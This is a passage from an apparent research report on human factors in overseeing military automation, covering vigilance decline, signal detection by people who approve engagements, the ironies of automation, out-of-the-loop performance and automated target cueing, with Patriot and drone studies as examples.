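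It makes sense to demand more evidence before deciding that an unlikely event has occurred. The watcher in the table has a d' of 2, considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, and uses the criterion that minimizes expected losses.

| Share of events that are signals | Signals reported | Non-signals reported |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% |

The watcher tells signals from other events equally well in every row and makes the fewest possible errors overall. Yet when 2% of events are signals, the watcher misses five out of six of them from the first minute.

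Part of the vigilance decrement may come from people learning how rare signals are. Craig (1978) reanalyzed 30 published studies and concluded that watchers expect too many signals at first, then lower their reporting rate toward the true rate. Expectations also carry over from training. People who practice with frequent signals detect more in later tests, whether signals in those tests are common or rare.

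### Exhaustion or boredom?

Researchers have debated two explanations of the decrement for decades. One is that watching is hard work, which uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it recovers. The other is that watching is dull, so people gradually turn their attention elsewhere, mostly to their own thoughts.

People rate quiet watches as demanding and frustrating, and Frankenhaeuser and colleagues (1971) found raised levels of stress hormones in people who spent three hours watching for changes in the brightness of a light. Depletion easily explains both findings. Early versions of the boredom theory, which attributed the decline in performance to falling arousal, did not, as *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out. But people also report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and they do better when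 researchers make the task more varied.

Adding work to the task should separate the two explanations, because it should make the decline steeper if attention is running out and shallower if monotony is to blame. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, list experiments with each result. One experiment found a marked decline under light and heavy loads but none under a moderate load. This would reconcile the two explanations, but the effect does not always replicate.

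Recent experiments have not settled it either. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 students in two experiments pick out targets while steering through a driving task for about 12 minutes. Performance declined on some measures, at different times and depending on how fast targets came. They see support for depletion, monotony and a third explanation, the opportunity-cost account, in which people keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing. Because the results fit all three explanations, they do little to distinguish them. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* is more informative because it reports that a weak electric current applied to the scalp reduced the decline only when the task was demanding. If that holds up, the declines under heavy and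 light loads probably have different causes.

How the military should address lapses in attention depends on what causes them. An exhausted operator needs rest, but a bored one may need more to do. Someone sorting dozens of fast tracks seems more likely to be exhausted, and someone on a quiet night watch more likely to be bored, though nobody has shown this for people who approve engagements.

### Does the decline occur outside the laboratory?

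Critics say the laboratory creates much of the decrement. Mackie (1987) and Casner and Schooler (2015) observed that people with monitoring jobs often get breaks from the screen. Hancock (2013) blames displays that bore participants and take away their sense of control, and he considers the decrement largely a product of forcing people to keep watch. Real operators also have varied duties and know that lives depend on their work. Some field evidence supports this view. In one study that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, radiologists' ability to detect signs of cancer in mammograms did not fall with time on the task.

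Motivation alone cannot keep people alert, because Mackworth's research began with motivated observers in wartime. The evidence for varied duties is stronger. In the 1960s, Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor complex displays with 6 to 36 sources of signals for several hours and found little or no decline in performance, although the participants still missed many signals. Two drone experiments suggest that being able to act on a threat also helps. Gunn and colleagues (2005) found that people became worse at noticing threat warnings during a simulated mission of about half an hour. In a follow-up, Parsons and colleagues (2007) let participants destroy each threat they detected, and the decline disappeared.

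The study closest to an approver's job is Wohleber et al. (2019), in which 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. About once every two minutes, software marked tanks in a photograph as enemy and recommended whether to authorize a strike. Students had 20 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation, and did other small tasks between decisions. The software was right 60% of the time for one group and 86.7% for the other.

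With the less reliable software, accuracy on strike decisions was fairly stable for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. With the more reliable software, the dip was smaller and came mainly between 60 and 90 minutes. After the first 45 minutes, students in both groups also let more images time out unopened. The decline therefore appeared in a varied task with prompts, but later than in Mackworth's test, which partly supports the critics. However, each 15-minute block contained only seven to nine strike decisions, so a few difficult photographs could explain some of the changes in accuracy.

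The late recovery is hard to explain with a simple depletion theory. Students could see on the map that the mission was nearly over, but knowing this should not restore a supply of attention that has run out. Wohleber et al. suggest that extra motivation made up for the shortage.

In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) tested 22 US soldiers in an Army drone simulator. The soldiers watched a map for threats and changed symbols, for two hours at 4 events a minute and two hours at 19. At the slow pace they got about 92% right in the first quarter of an hour, 88% in the second and roughly 80% from then on. At the fast pace they averaged about 91%. This is weak evidence that boredom reduces accuracy, because the combined analysis of both paces found no significant effect on accuracy, and in a second session accuracy also fell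 at the fast pace. The report's account of response times also contradicts its own figures. The researchers tried bright light and a second task as remedies, but neither had a clear benefit.

Even four events a minute is busy compared with many real missions. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues ran four-hour simulations in which the operator had to act only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants became less able to stay focused on the task as the hours passed.

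Soldiers on simulated sentry duty showed a similar weakness. In Johnson and McMenemy (1989), they spent three hours in a foxhole position with a rifle simulator, watching for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. They became slower to detect the targets, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) warn air-defense designers that even highly motivated operators struggle to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour. That figure comes from general vigilance research, so it is not separate evidence about air-defense crews. They add that making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write entries without thinking about what they mean.

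In some respects, laboratory tasks are easier than the real job. Volunteers usually arrive rested, while MIT News quotes a former Predator drone squadron commander as saying that missions can run for months without a day of rest. In a simulated radar task, Bergström and colleagues (1973) found that detections fell from 100% after 6 hours without sleep to 70% after 66 hours. A quiet watch may also be poor preparation for a sudden attack. When Krulewitz and colleagues (1975) abruptly raised the pace of events, people detected fewer signals than those who had worked at the fast pace throughout.

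The critics are right that Mackworth's half-hour figure doesn't apply to every operations room. Varied work can delay the decline in alertness, and sometimes prevents it. But soldiers and students in fairly realistic simulations do become less alert over time, most clearly when little is happening.

### With and without a prompt

Supervisors who only watch an automatic system do a job much like watching Mackworth's clock. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, note that monitoring becomes a vigilance task when the computer makes every decision and acts alone. Patriot's automatic mode comes close to that, and an officer whose attention wanders for 20 seconds can miss the whole 15-second chance to veto. On USS Gettysburg, the people on watch got no prompt that the identification system had failed, and they did not notice the failure.

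An approver in semi-automatic mode, or one working through a list of proposed targets, gets a prompt for each decision. The prompt largely prevents the approver from missing a decision by looking away at the wrong moment, and if the approver misses the prompt anyway, the weapon does not fire. The vigilance decrement is therefore a weaker argument against approval by consent than against supervision by veto.

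However, an approver who is prompted for each decision still has to notice when the proposal is wrong. If the software is right 98% of the time, wrong proposals are the 2% signals in the table above. An approver who discriminates fairly well (a d' of 2) and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad would catch only 17% of them, even when fresh and attentive. To get back to 84%, the approver would have to consider a missed error 49 times as bad as a needless refusal. That weighting may well be right when the mistake would kill civilians, but commanders would have to want it and accept that approvers would also refuse 16% of sound proposals.

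The drone experiment by Wohleber et al. also does not show how approvers handle rare errors, because even the better software was wrong in more than one case in eight. It is evidence against the idea that tired people simply approve more. On strike decisions, the students agreed with the software less as time went on, and by the end they relied on it less than its accuracy warranted.

Prompts also stop once the approver consents, so the officer in the warehouse case may get no alert if the situation there changes before the attack.

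## Can a supervisor step back in when automation fails?

A supervisor who notices that an automatic system has gone wrong still has to work out what happened, then take over or make the system safe. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation itself makes people worse at this. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

### The ironies of automation

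The argument begins with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the operator's work as they can. They leave the operator whatever they don't know how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. (Hawley made the same complaint about Patriot two decades later.) The easy, routine work disappears, and the operator mostly watches and takes over when something unusual happens.

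Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects back and forth. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. If the readings then swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. People usually have to take over because something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

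Taking over also requires knowledge of the system. People recall what they know about an industrial plant more easily if they use that knowledge often, and they learn it properly only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who suddenly has to step in gets no such preparation and acts on very little information.

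Bainbridge calls checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task", and this part of the argument bears most directly on approvers. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. A person therefore cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the decision looks acceptable. It is unclear why human judgment should be good enough to approve a decision that it was not good enough to make.

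That argument goes too far for some approvers, because a person may have information that the computer lacks. Someone on USS Gettysburg who had the carrier's list of jets still in the air could have questioned the "unknown" tags without redoing the ship's calculations. The argument applies fully when the approver sees only what the software has already processed.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on observations and earlier studies, so it does not estimate how large these effects are. It also does not imply that operators always defer to the machine. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

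### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

Researchers later named this difficulty the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which people who have been monitoring a task instead of doing it intervene more slowly and less effectively. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995 with a car navigation task. An expert system, software that applies rules taken from specialists, helped participants choose what to do. Participants' control ranged from deciding alone to leaving everything to the software. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

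People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Automation had impaired comprehension, the second level of awareness, but not perception, the first level, so participants still knew the basic facts but were less able to say what they meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. The loss was smaller when participants kept more control over the decisions.

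If the participants had stopped watching, they would have missed the facts too. An alarm or eye-tracker that confirms an officer is looking at the console would therefore not solve the problem Endsley and Kiris found.

In slides from 2000, Endsley adds that operators must keep track of both the process and the state of the automation controlling it. Her examples include an Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The Patriot director who ordered "ready" in 2003 made a similar mistake about how the machine would respond to a command.

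### Automation that informs and automation that chooses

A system can automate different parts of a decision. Human factors researchers commonly divide a decision into four stages, which apply to the two cases from the start of this report as follows.

| Stage | Patriot | Software that proposes targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Detects an object and opens a track | Picks out relevant video, calls and reports |
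| Analyzing it | Classifies the track as a missile or an airplane | Forecasts the next delivery to the warehouse |
| Choosing an action | Puts the track forward as a target | Ranks the warehouse and suggests a weapon |
| Carrying it out | Fires unless someone stops it, in automatic mode | None, because an aircrew attacks later |

The degree of automation is higher when the machine does more of the work within a stage or covers later stages. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. A value of +1 means that the measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 means that it fell with every increase, and 0 means that it had no consistent direction.

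| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves routine work and usually makes it easier, but people do worse when they suddenly have to work without it. The team found no degree of automation that brought these benefits without added risk.

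The pattern looked much stronger in the six experiments that compared automation that only informs people with automation that also chooses an action, where the correlation with performance after failure was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose the action themselves keep the situation in mind and so are better prepared if the automation stops. If they are right, software that only assembles the evidence about a warehouse is safer than software that also recommends an attack, even if the same officer must approve the attack in either case.

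The −0.90 figure is weak evidence, though, because the team's own table shows that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. The overall figure of −0.34 comes from nine experiments whose correlations range from −1 to +0.33. The awareness result is also partly circular, because the team counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness. The studies support the conclusion that sudden failures tend to hurt performance more under heavier automation, but they do not establish a sharp boundary between informing and choosing.

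### Submarine tracks, weapon release and air traffic

The closest naval evidence comes from the University of Western Australia, where Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and colleagues had people track and classify vessels from a simulated submarine. In an experiment published in 2021, one group worked without automation, while two others used automation that later failed. One of these two groups received recommended actions and had to carry them out, and the other had software that acted by itself.

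Recommendations improved performance on the tasks they covered and lowered workload, but participants did worse on their other tasks. Software that acted by itself also lowered workload, and it did its own tasks perfectly until it failed. It did not reduce situation awareness or performance on other tasks compared with having no automation, and on the main measure its users returned to manual work as well as the other participants. However, they were less likely to notice the failure than people who had been acting on recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified vessels less accurately than people who had never had automation.

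These results only partly match the lumberjack effect. Awareness did not fall, so poor awareness cannot easily explain why people missed the failure. One possible reason is that people look at the vessel again each time they act on a recommendation, but have no need to look when they supervise automatic actions. For air defense, this suggests that operators are more likely to notice faulty software in semi-automatic mode than in automatic mode, even with the same display and knowledge.

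*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) supports the same conclusion with an experiment using simulated weapons. In one condition, a computer located and identified the target, but the pilot still made the decision to release the weapon. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, and the paper recommends leaving the final release to pilots because they perform better that way. However, faster monitoring does not show that pilots would catch a misidentified target. An alert pilot might still release the weapon at the wrong vehicle.

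Loft's group has since turned to simulated air traffic control. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students had to keep aircraft safely apart. For half the students, software highlighted every pair of aircraft converging at the same altitude, and the student judged whether the two aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by changing one aircraft's altitude. In both groups, the software handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six, which the students had to find and resolve themselves.

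The two groups resolved about the same share of the missed conflicts, but students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer. Students with the simpler aid also intervened more often when there was no need, so some of their speed may come from a greater readiness to intervene rather than a better grasp of the traffic.

A 12-second delay would use up most of the 15 seconds an operator has to veto a launch in Patriot's automatic mode. The figure can't be applied directly to Patriot, because the students were watching slowly converging aircraft and had no countdown. But a delay that did not make the students less accurate could decide the outcome of an engagement. Patriot allows an operator who reaches the right answer after launch to abort the missile, but there may be little time left to do so.

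Griffiths and colleagues also asked students every three minutes how they felt. When a student's workload was one point above that student's own average on a ten-point scale, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of about 1.75. Tiredness had a smaller effect in the same direction. The workload result does not fit the idea that heavy automation harms performance mainly by leaving people too little to do. Students did better after their trust in the software rose, whereas rising trust had made participants slower in the researchers' previous experiment. The researchers could not replicate several of their earlier results, so a commander should not rely on such ratings to decide when an operator is fit to take over.

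A possible remedy is to run a simple aid alongside the advanced one. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), also from Loft's university, concludes that this could help when only the advanced system fails, but could make matters worse if the simple aid fails too. On Gettysburg, for example, both the data link and the transponder system were unreliable.

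### Do professionals lose out in the same way?

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled. Only one of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure tested working professionals (air traffic controllers), and it found no effect of the degree of automation. Licensed operators on a realistic simulator might cope better because they know the system well and work as a crew.

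Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology reanalyzed four nuclear power simulator studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In one from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of events and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, they concluded that the expected losses of performance were absent.

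In another of the four studies, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce a team of experts' ranking of six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. They counted active controllers, automatic programs and manual actions, but could get almost any ranking depending on the formula they used. If experts cannot say which of two real jobs is more automated, a law relating performance to the degree of automation is of limited use to a designer.

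*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports their most direct test. Licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scale nuclear simulator with varying degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how crews handled failures.

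Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who conducted the meta-analysis, object in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the software helping the crews never failed. A valve in the plant did, and working software might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also criticize the awareness test because it asked operators which plant measurements were important, not what the current values were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and it had no measure of routine performance for comparison. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt further out of the loop as automation increased.

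Jamieson and Skraaning replied that null results are also informative and that they suspect the effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. Other work in realistic settings gives them some support. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* compared three levels of automation in railway signaling. Workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. But automation can help with a disrupted timetable or a broken valve, so neither problem tests what people do when the automation itself is wrong.

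That objection is the most important one for weapon approval. The nuclear crews were like a Patriot crew whose software correctly reports a surprising attack, whereas an approver is there to guard against software reporting an attack that is not happening. The nuclear study therefore offers little reassurance that professionals would catch such an error. It does show that the losses found in students may not apply to trained crews, and the one experiment with air traffic controllers supports that caution.

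The dispute also led Skraaning and Jamieson to ask what counts as a failure. In 2024 they distinguished three kinds: a single component or function breaks down, the automation works as built but receives bad data, or its design does not suit the people who use it. Most failures in laboratory studies are of the first kind and occur at random. In 2003, however, radar interference caused Patriot's software to report a false missile, and crews can learn to expect such faults if someone tells them when they occur. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate experts who know a system's weak points.

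The results may also overestimate how well supervisors can step back in. The air traffic software missed one conflict in five, so the students had good reason to keep checking. Earlier research found that people often miss an automatic system's first failure and detect later ones better, but in a real engagement the first failure may kill a friendly crew.

### Recovery in minutes and in seconds

These experiments lasted hours, not years, so none of them tested Bainbridge's claim that manual skill fades. Karimpour, Figari and Martelli (2026) raise the same concern about ship engineers, who may lose the ability to connect generators by hand because automatic systems normally do it. If a ship blacks out near the coast and its engineers can't connect the generators by hand, it can lose its steering and run aground. The corresponding skill for a Patriot officer is identifying a track from its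 speed, route and history without the computer's label. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical.

How much such skill can help depends on how fast the failure unfolds and how easily and cheaply the process can be stopped. Bainbridge recommends shutting the process down when that is easy and cheap. If the process can keep running safely for several minutes, a person may have time to diagnose the fault. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, even a fully attentive operator cannot help, and the response has to be automatic. Bainbridge advises against building the plant if engineers cannot make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable.

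For an approver, shutting down means refusing to fire. The officer with the warehouse on the screen usually loses little by refusing and can ask analysts to go through the evidence by hand. Refusing also works for a Patriot crew that distrusts its software when no attack is under way. During a missile attack, however, holding fire may let a real missile through, so the crew has to identify the track itself in whatever time is left. Recovery is therefore hardest during the kind of attack the Army introduced the automatic mode to handle.

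Crews can gain some time by practicing a response until it is automatic. Patriot's Weapon Safe control allows this kind of response, because an operator can use it to block automatic firing without first working out what is wrong. Bainbridge warns that these drills cover only the failures that trainers foresee. For other failures, operators need practice in solving unfamiliar problems, which the rote drills that Hawley described in Patriot training did not provide.

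Supervisors must know that automation has failed before they can recover from the failure. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Practice at working without a system will not help a crew that, like Gettysburg's, believes the system is still working.

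## Do automated target cues help people find and identify targets?

In automated target cueing, software marks the places or objects it classifies as possible targets, for instance with an arrow, a box or a circle on a screen. These cues can influence an engagement long before anyone has to approve it, by showing people where to look. They inform people without choosing an action for them, and that kind of automation seemed less risky in the experiments on sudden failures.

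A cue draws a person's eyes to one place. It is also evidence that a target is there, so the person can reasonably call a marked object a target on less visual evidence than an unmarked one. But people may look at unmarked places later, more briefly or not at all. Some stop searching once they find one target, which researchers call satisfaction of search.

### Marked and unmarked targets

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested the benefits and drawbacks of cues with eight Army personnel and eight civilians. Each participant sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and wore glasses that imitated a helmet display. In each trial, the participant searched for a tank, a soldier or a land mine without knowing which it would be. Every tank and half of the mines had a cue, an arrow that pointed toward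 the target and turned into a frame once the target was in view. In one trial in ten, a nuclear device also stood near the tank or soldier. It never had a cue, but it stood out from the terrain more than the other targets did, and the researchers told participants that reporting it took priority.

The benefit of cueing is clearest for the mines, because they appeared both with and without a cue. Participants found cued mines much faster than uncued ones, and about as accurately. The drawback appeared with the nuclear device, which participants reported 72% of the time when it stood near an uncued soldier but only 53% of the time when it stood near a cued tank.

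That comparison has two weaknesses. Tanks always had a cue and soldiers never did, so participants may have reported the tanks first partly because tanks are easier to see. Each trial also ended with the first report, so the experiment does not show whether participants who reported the tank would have gone on to find the device. But an approver who decides on one proposal and moves straight to the next also stops searching after the first decision. The officer in the warehouse case might study the marked trucks, approve the entry and never notice an unmarked school bus in the yard.

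Later work suggests that people neglect their surroundings less when they know a cue can be wrong. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people detected more unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. *Enhancing visual search performance*, a dissertation with three experiments, repeated the basic test on a desktop screen, in an augmented-reality headset and in moving virtual scenes. Cues improved the search every time, and people blindly followed the wrong ones. But people showed only a trend toward missing the uncued high-priority target, so it is uncertain how strongly cues narrow attention in more realistic scenes.

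### What a mark is worth

Suppose software examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. If it marks 95% of the targets and 5% of the other objects, it will mark an average of 9.5 targets and 49.5 non-targets.

| Group | Objects | Real targets | Chance that an object is a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Marked | 59 | 9.5 | 16% |
| Unmarked | 941 | 0.5 | 0.05% |

About five out of six marks are wrong, because non-targets far outnumber targets. The cue still helps, because it cuts the search from 1,000 objects to 59 and misses only one target in twenty. But someone who hears that the software is 95% accurate may assume that 95% of its marks are right, when only 16% are.

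An approver now checks the 59 marked objects. With a d' of 2, a neutral criterion, and errors unrelated to the software's, the approver would approve attacks on about eight real targets and about eight false ones. Half of the approved attacks would hit the wrong thing, even though both the software and the person discriminate well.

A stricter criterion reduces errors overall but misses more real targets. An approver trying to make as few errors as possible would approve about 5.4 real targets and 1.7 false ones. Roughly three-quarters of the approvals would be correct, but the approver would miss four of the marked real targets. This approver would be using the software about as well as possible, even while refusing nearly nine in ten marks.

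Fewer than one in 1,800 unmarked objects is a target, so the same approver would need overwhelming evidence to report one. Without software, the approver would report about 10% of targets. With it, the approver would report 57% of marked targets and 0.3% of unmarked ones. People can therefore miss unmarked targets without any lapse of attention, because the missing mark is fairly good evidence that nothing is there. This also makes people a poor safeguard against the software's misses, unless they have been told to treat missing such targets as especially serious.

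### Telling friend from enemy

After detecting a target, a person must still identify it as friendly or hostile. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017), 28 soldiers did both tasks with human figures in a virtual environment, by day and by night, with and without automatic detection. The software helped them detect the figures, especially at night. They were also better at telling friendly from hostile figures when the software had marked them.

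The researchers also varied whether the software was better at detecting hostile figures, better at detecting friendly ones, or equally good at both. When the software is biased, a mark is evidence of a figure's identity. If it marks 90% of hostile figures and 50% of friendly ones, and the two are equally common, a marked figure has a 64% chance of being hostile before anyone looks at it closely. Soldiers should therefore require somewhat less further evidence to call it hostile. The soldiers did shift their criterion with the software's bias, but less than they ideally should have, an effect psychologists call "sluggish beta". The paper suggests telling operators about a known bias.

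This is one of the more encouraging findings about cueing, because the participants were soldiers and their sensitivity improved, not just their willingness to say "hostile". But the benefit depends on soldiers seeing the figure itself. A Patriot officer who sees only a symbol for each track gains little from a cue that draws attention to it.

The way a display draws the cue may also matter. In the experiment by Yeh and colleagues, participants had to tell friend from enemy by which way a tank or soldier was facing. They were more accurate when the frame stayed in a fixed part of the display than when it sat directly over the target. The researchers had warned that a frame over the target could hide details people need to identify it. This cannot fully explain the result, because the test also included soldiers, which never had a frame. Still, the risk of hiding details is a reason to let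 an approver switch off the markings and see the bare image.

### False marks and missing marks

A cueing system can mark something that is not a target (a false alarm) or fail to mark something that is (a miss). In this research, compliance means acting when the system gives a cue, and reliance means taking no action when it gives none. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) describes the usual expectation that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. A soldier who has responded to many false marks would then respond less to the next one, while a soldier who has found unmarked tanks would search unmarked ground more carefully.

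Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision warning aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms. False alarms are usually more noticeable than misses, so the researchers made the two equally conspicuous. People complied more with the aid prone to misses and relied more on the one prone to false alarms, but their trust fell by a similar amount with both. A commander who asks operators only how much they trust a system will therefore not learn which of its errors they are guarding against.

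Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) got a different result in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*. They asked 140 students and paid online workers to click on every tank in a series of computer-generated grassland scenes, with no time limit. Software put icons over supposed tanks. Its only errors were failing to mark tanks for one group and marking houses for the other. Its reliability varied from 25% to 100%, and participants also searched some scenes without any icons.

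People never performed worse with missing icons than with no aid, because they searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves. False icons did harm even when there were relatively few of them. People who saw false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people in the missing-icon group, although the software had marked every tank in their scenes. They were also twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. As false icons became more common, they accepted more of the false ones and fewer of the true ones. They had become worse at telling true icons from false ones, rather than simply warier, which is the usual effect of false alarms. They also spent less time on each scene, and the researchers suspect that they gave up.

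The design probably exaggerates the contrast. At 25% reliability, the scenes with missing icons contained 36 tanks, while the scenes with false icons contained only nine, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Soldiers looking for tanks that might kill them would also presumably try harder than online participants paid three dollars. Monfort and colleagues accept this but expect the extra effort to tire soldiers on a long mission.

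Commanders who fear missing an enemy will want the software's threshold set low, so that it marks anything suspicious. But if false marks make operators careless, they may miss more enemies than they would with a stricter setting. Participants' trust ratings would not have revealed this problem, because they were about the same in both groups.

### The ideal combination

A person and a cueing system often have different evidence, so together they should do better than either alone. Signal detection theory gives a limit for this. If their errors are independent, the best possible combination has

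d' = √(d'human² + d'machine²)

A person with a d' of 1.5 and software with a d' of 2.0 can therefore reach √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5.

To see why, suppose both rate how target-like an object is, in standard deviations of their own noise. The ideal method multiplies each rating by its source's sensitivity and adds the results. The average total is then 1.5 × 1.5 + 2.0 × 2.0 = 6.25 higher for targets than for non-targets. The total's standard deviation is √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5, so the combined sensitivity is 6.25 / 2.5 = 2.5.

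Most cues show only a mark or no mark rather than a number, which loses some information. If targets and non-targets are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the possibilities are as follows.

| Who decides | d' | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1.5 | 77% |
| Person who follows the software in a random half of cases | about 1.7 | 81% |
| Software alone | 2.0 | 84% |
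| Person who makes ideal use of a mark | about 2.3 | 87% |
| Person who makes ideal use of the software's full evidence | 2.5 | 89% |

A person who overrules the software at random does worse than the software alone. To improve on the software, the person has to accept its answer when their own evidence is weak and overrule it when that evidence is strong.

People with decision aids perform less than ideally. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) cites work by Bartlett and Jason McCarley on this, and its own experiment is a clear example. In it, 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. Half the images contained a weapon. In half the experiment, a red or green signal showed participants whether the software had found one. In every 60 images, the software missed one weapon and raised eight false alarms, which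 corresponds to a d' of about 2.5.

Participants did worse with this aid than without it. The researchers attribute this to the aid's moderate reliability and conclude that an aid may not help if it is no better than the person using it. But under the formula, even a weak aid should help a little, and a person can always ignore it, so the harm must come from how people used the signal. The participants were beginners who got a brief glimpse of each whole image and then could see only a small part at a time, so experienced screeners might combine the evidence better.

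### Naval personnel searching the seabed

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty military personnel formally trained in their job of searching sonar images of the ocean floor for threats. The researchers inserted five targets of the main type and five of other types into each set of sonar data from practice missions. Dashed circles marked possible targets of the main type, and participants had to accept or reject each circle, much as an approver does.

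Participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., around midnight and 7 a.m. the next day. One of the two daytime sessions had no cues. Participants found almost the same share of the main targets in both daytime sessions, 79.4% with cues and 78.7% without. The cues didn't save time either. Sessions with cues took 103 minutes on average and sessions without them took 89, although the evidence for that difference is weak.

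The accept-or-reject decisions are more encouraging. In the daytime, participants accepted 78% of the correct cues and 27% of the wrong ones. After a night without sleep, they accepted 81% and 23%. Those group averages correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 1.4 by day and 1.6 the next morning, with little bias toward accepting or rejecting. Participants rejected about three-quarters of the wrong cues, so their approval was not merely nominal. But accepting the other quarter would be serious if each acceptance launched a weapon.

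The share of targets found also stayed close to 80% throughout the night. The cues may not be the reason, because nobody searched without them while tired, and an earlier study by the same team found that trained personnel kept up their performance without cues. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice are more likely explanations.

Participants became worse at judging whether their own detections were correct. They rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated how well these ratings separated correct detections from false alarms. A score of 0.5 means the ratings separate the two no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The score fell from 0.75 in the daytime to 0.70 the next morning. Confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6, but confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5.

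That decline is modest, but it matters because commanders use the ratings to decide what to send to confirm or neutralize a threat. If operators become surer of their mistakes, people further along the chain are less likely to question those mistakes. Participants' trust in the cues also fell, from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, while their acceptance of cues hardly changed. Lack of sleep may not be the only cause, since participants had also had three sessions to notice the cues' errors.

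The researchers kept the reliability of the cues secret because they had modeled the cues on systems in service. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how close these operators came to the ideal combination, or tell whether the cues failed to help because they were poor or because the operators used them poorly.

### When an imperfect cue still helps

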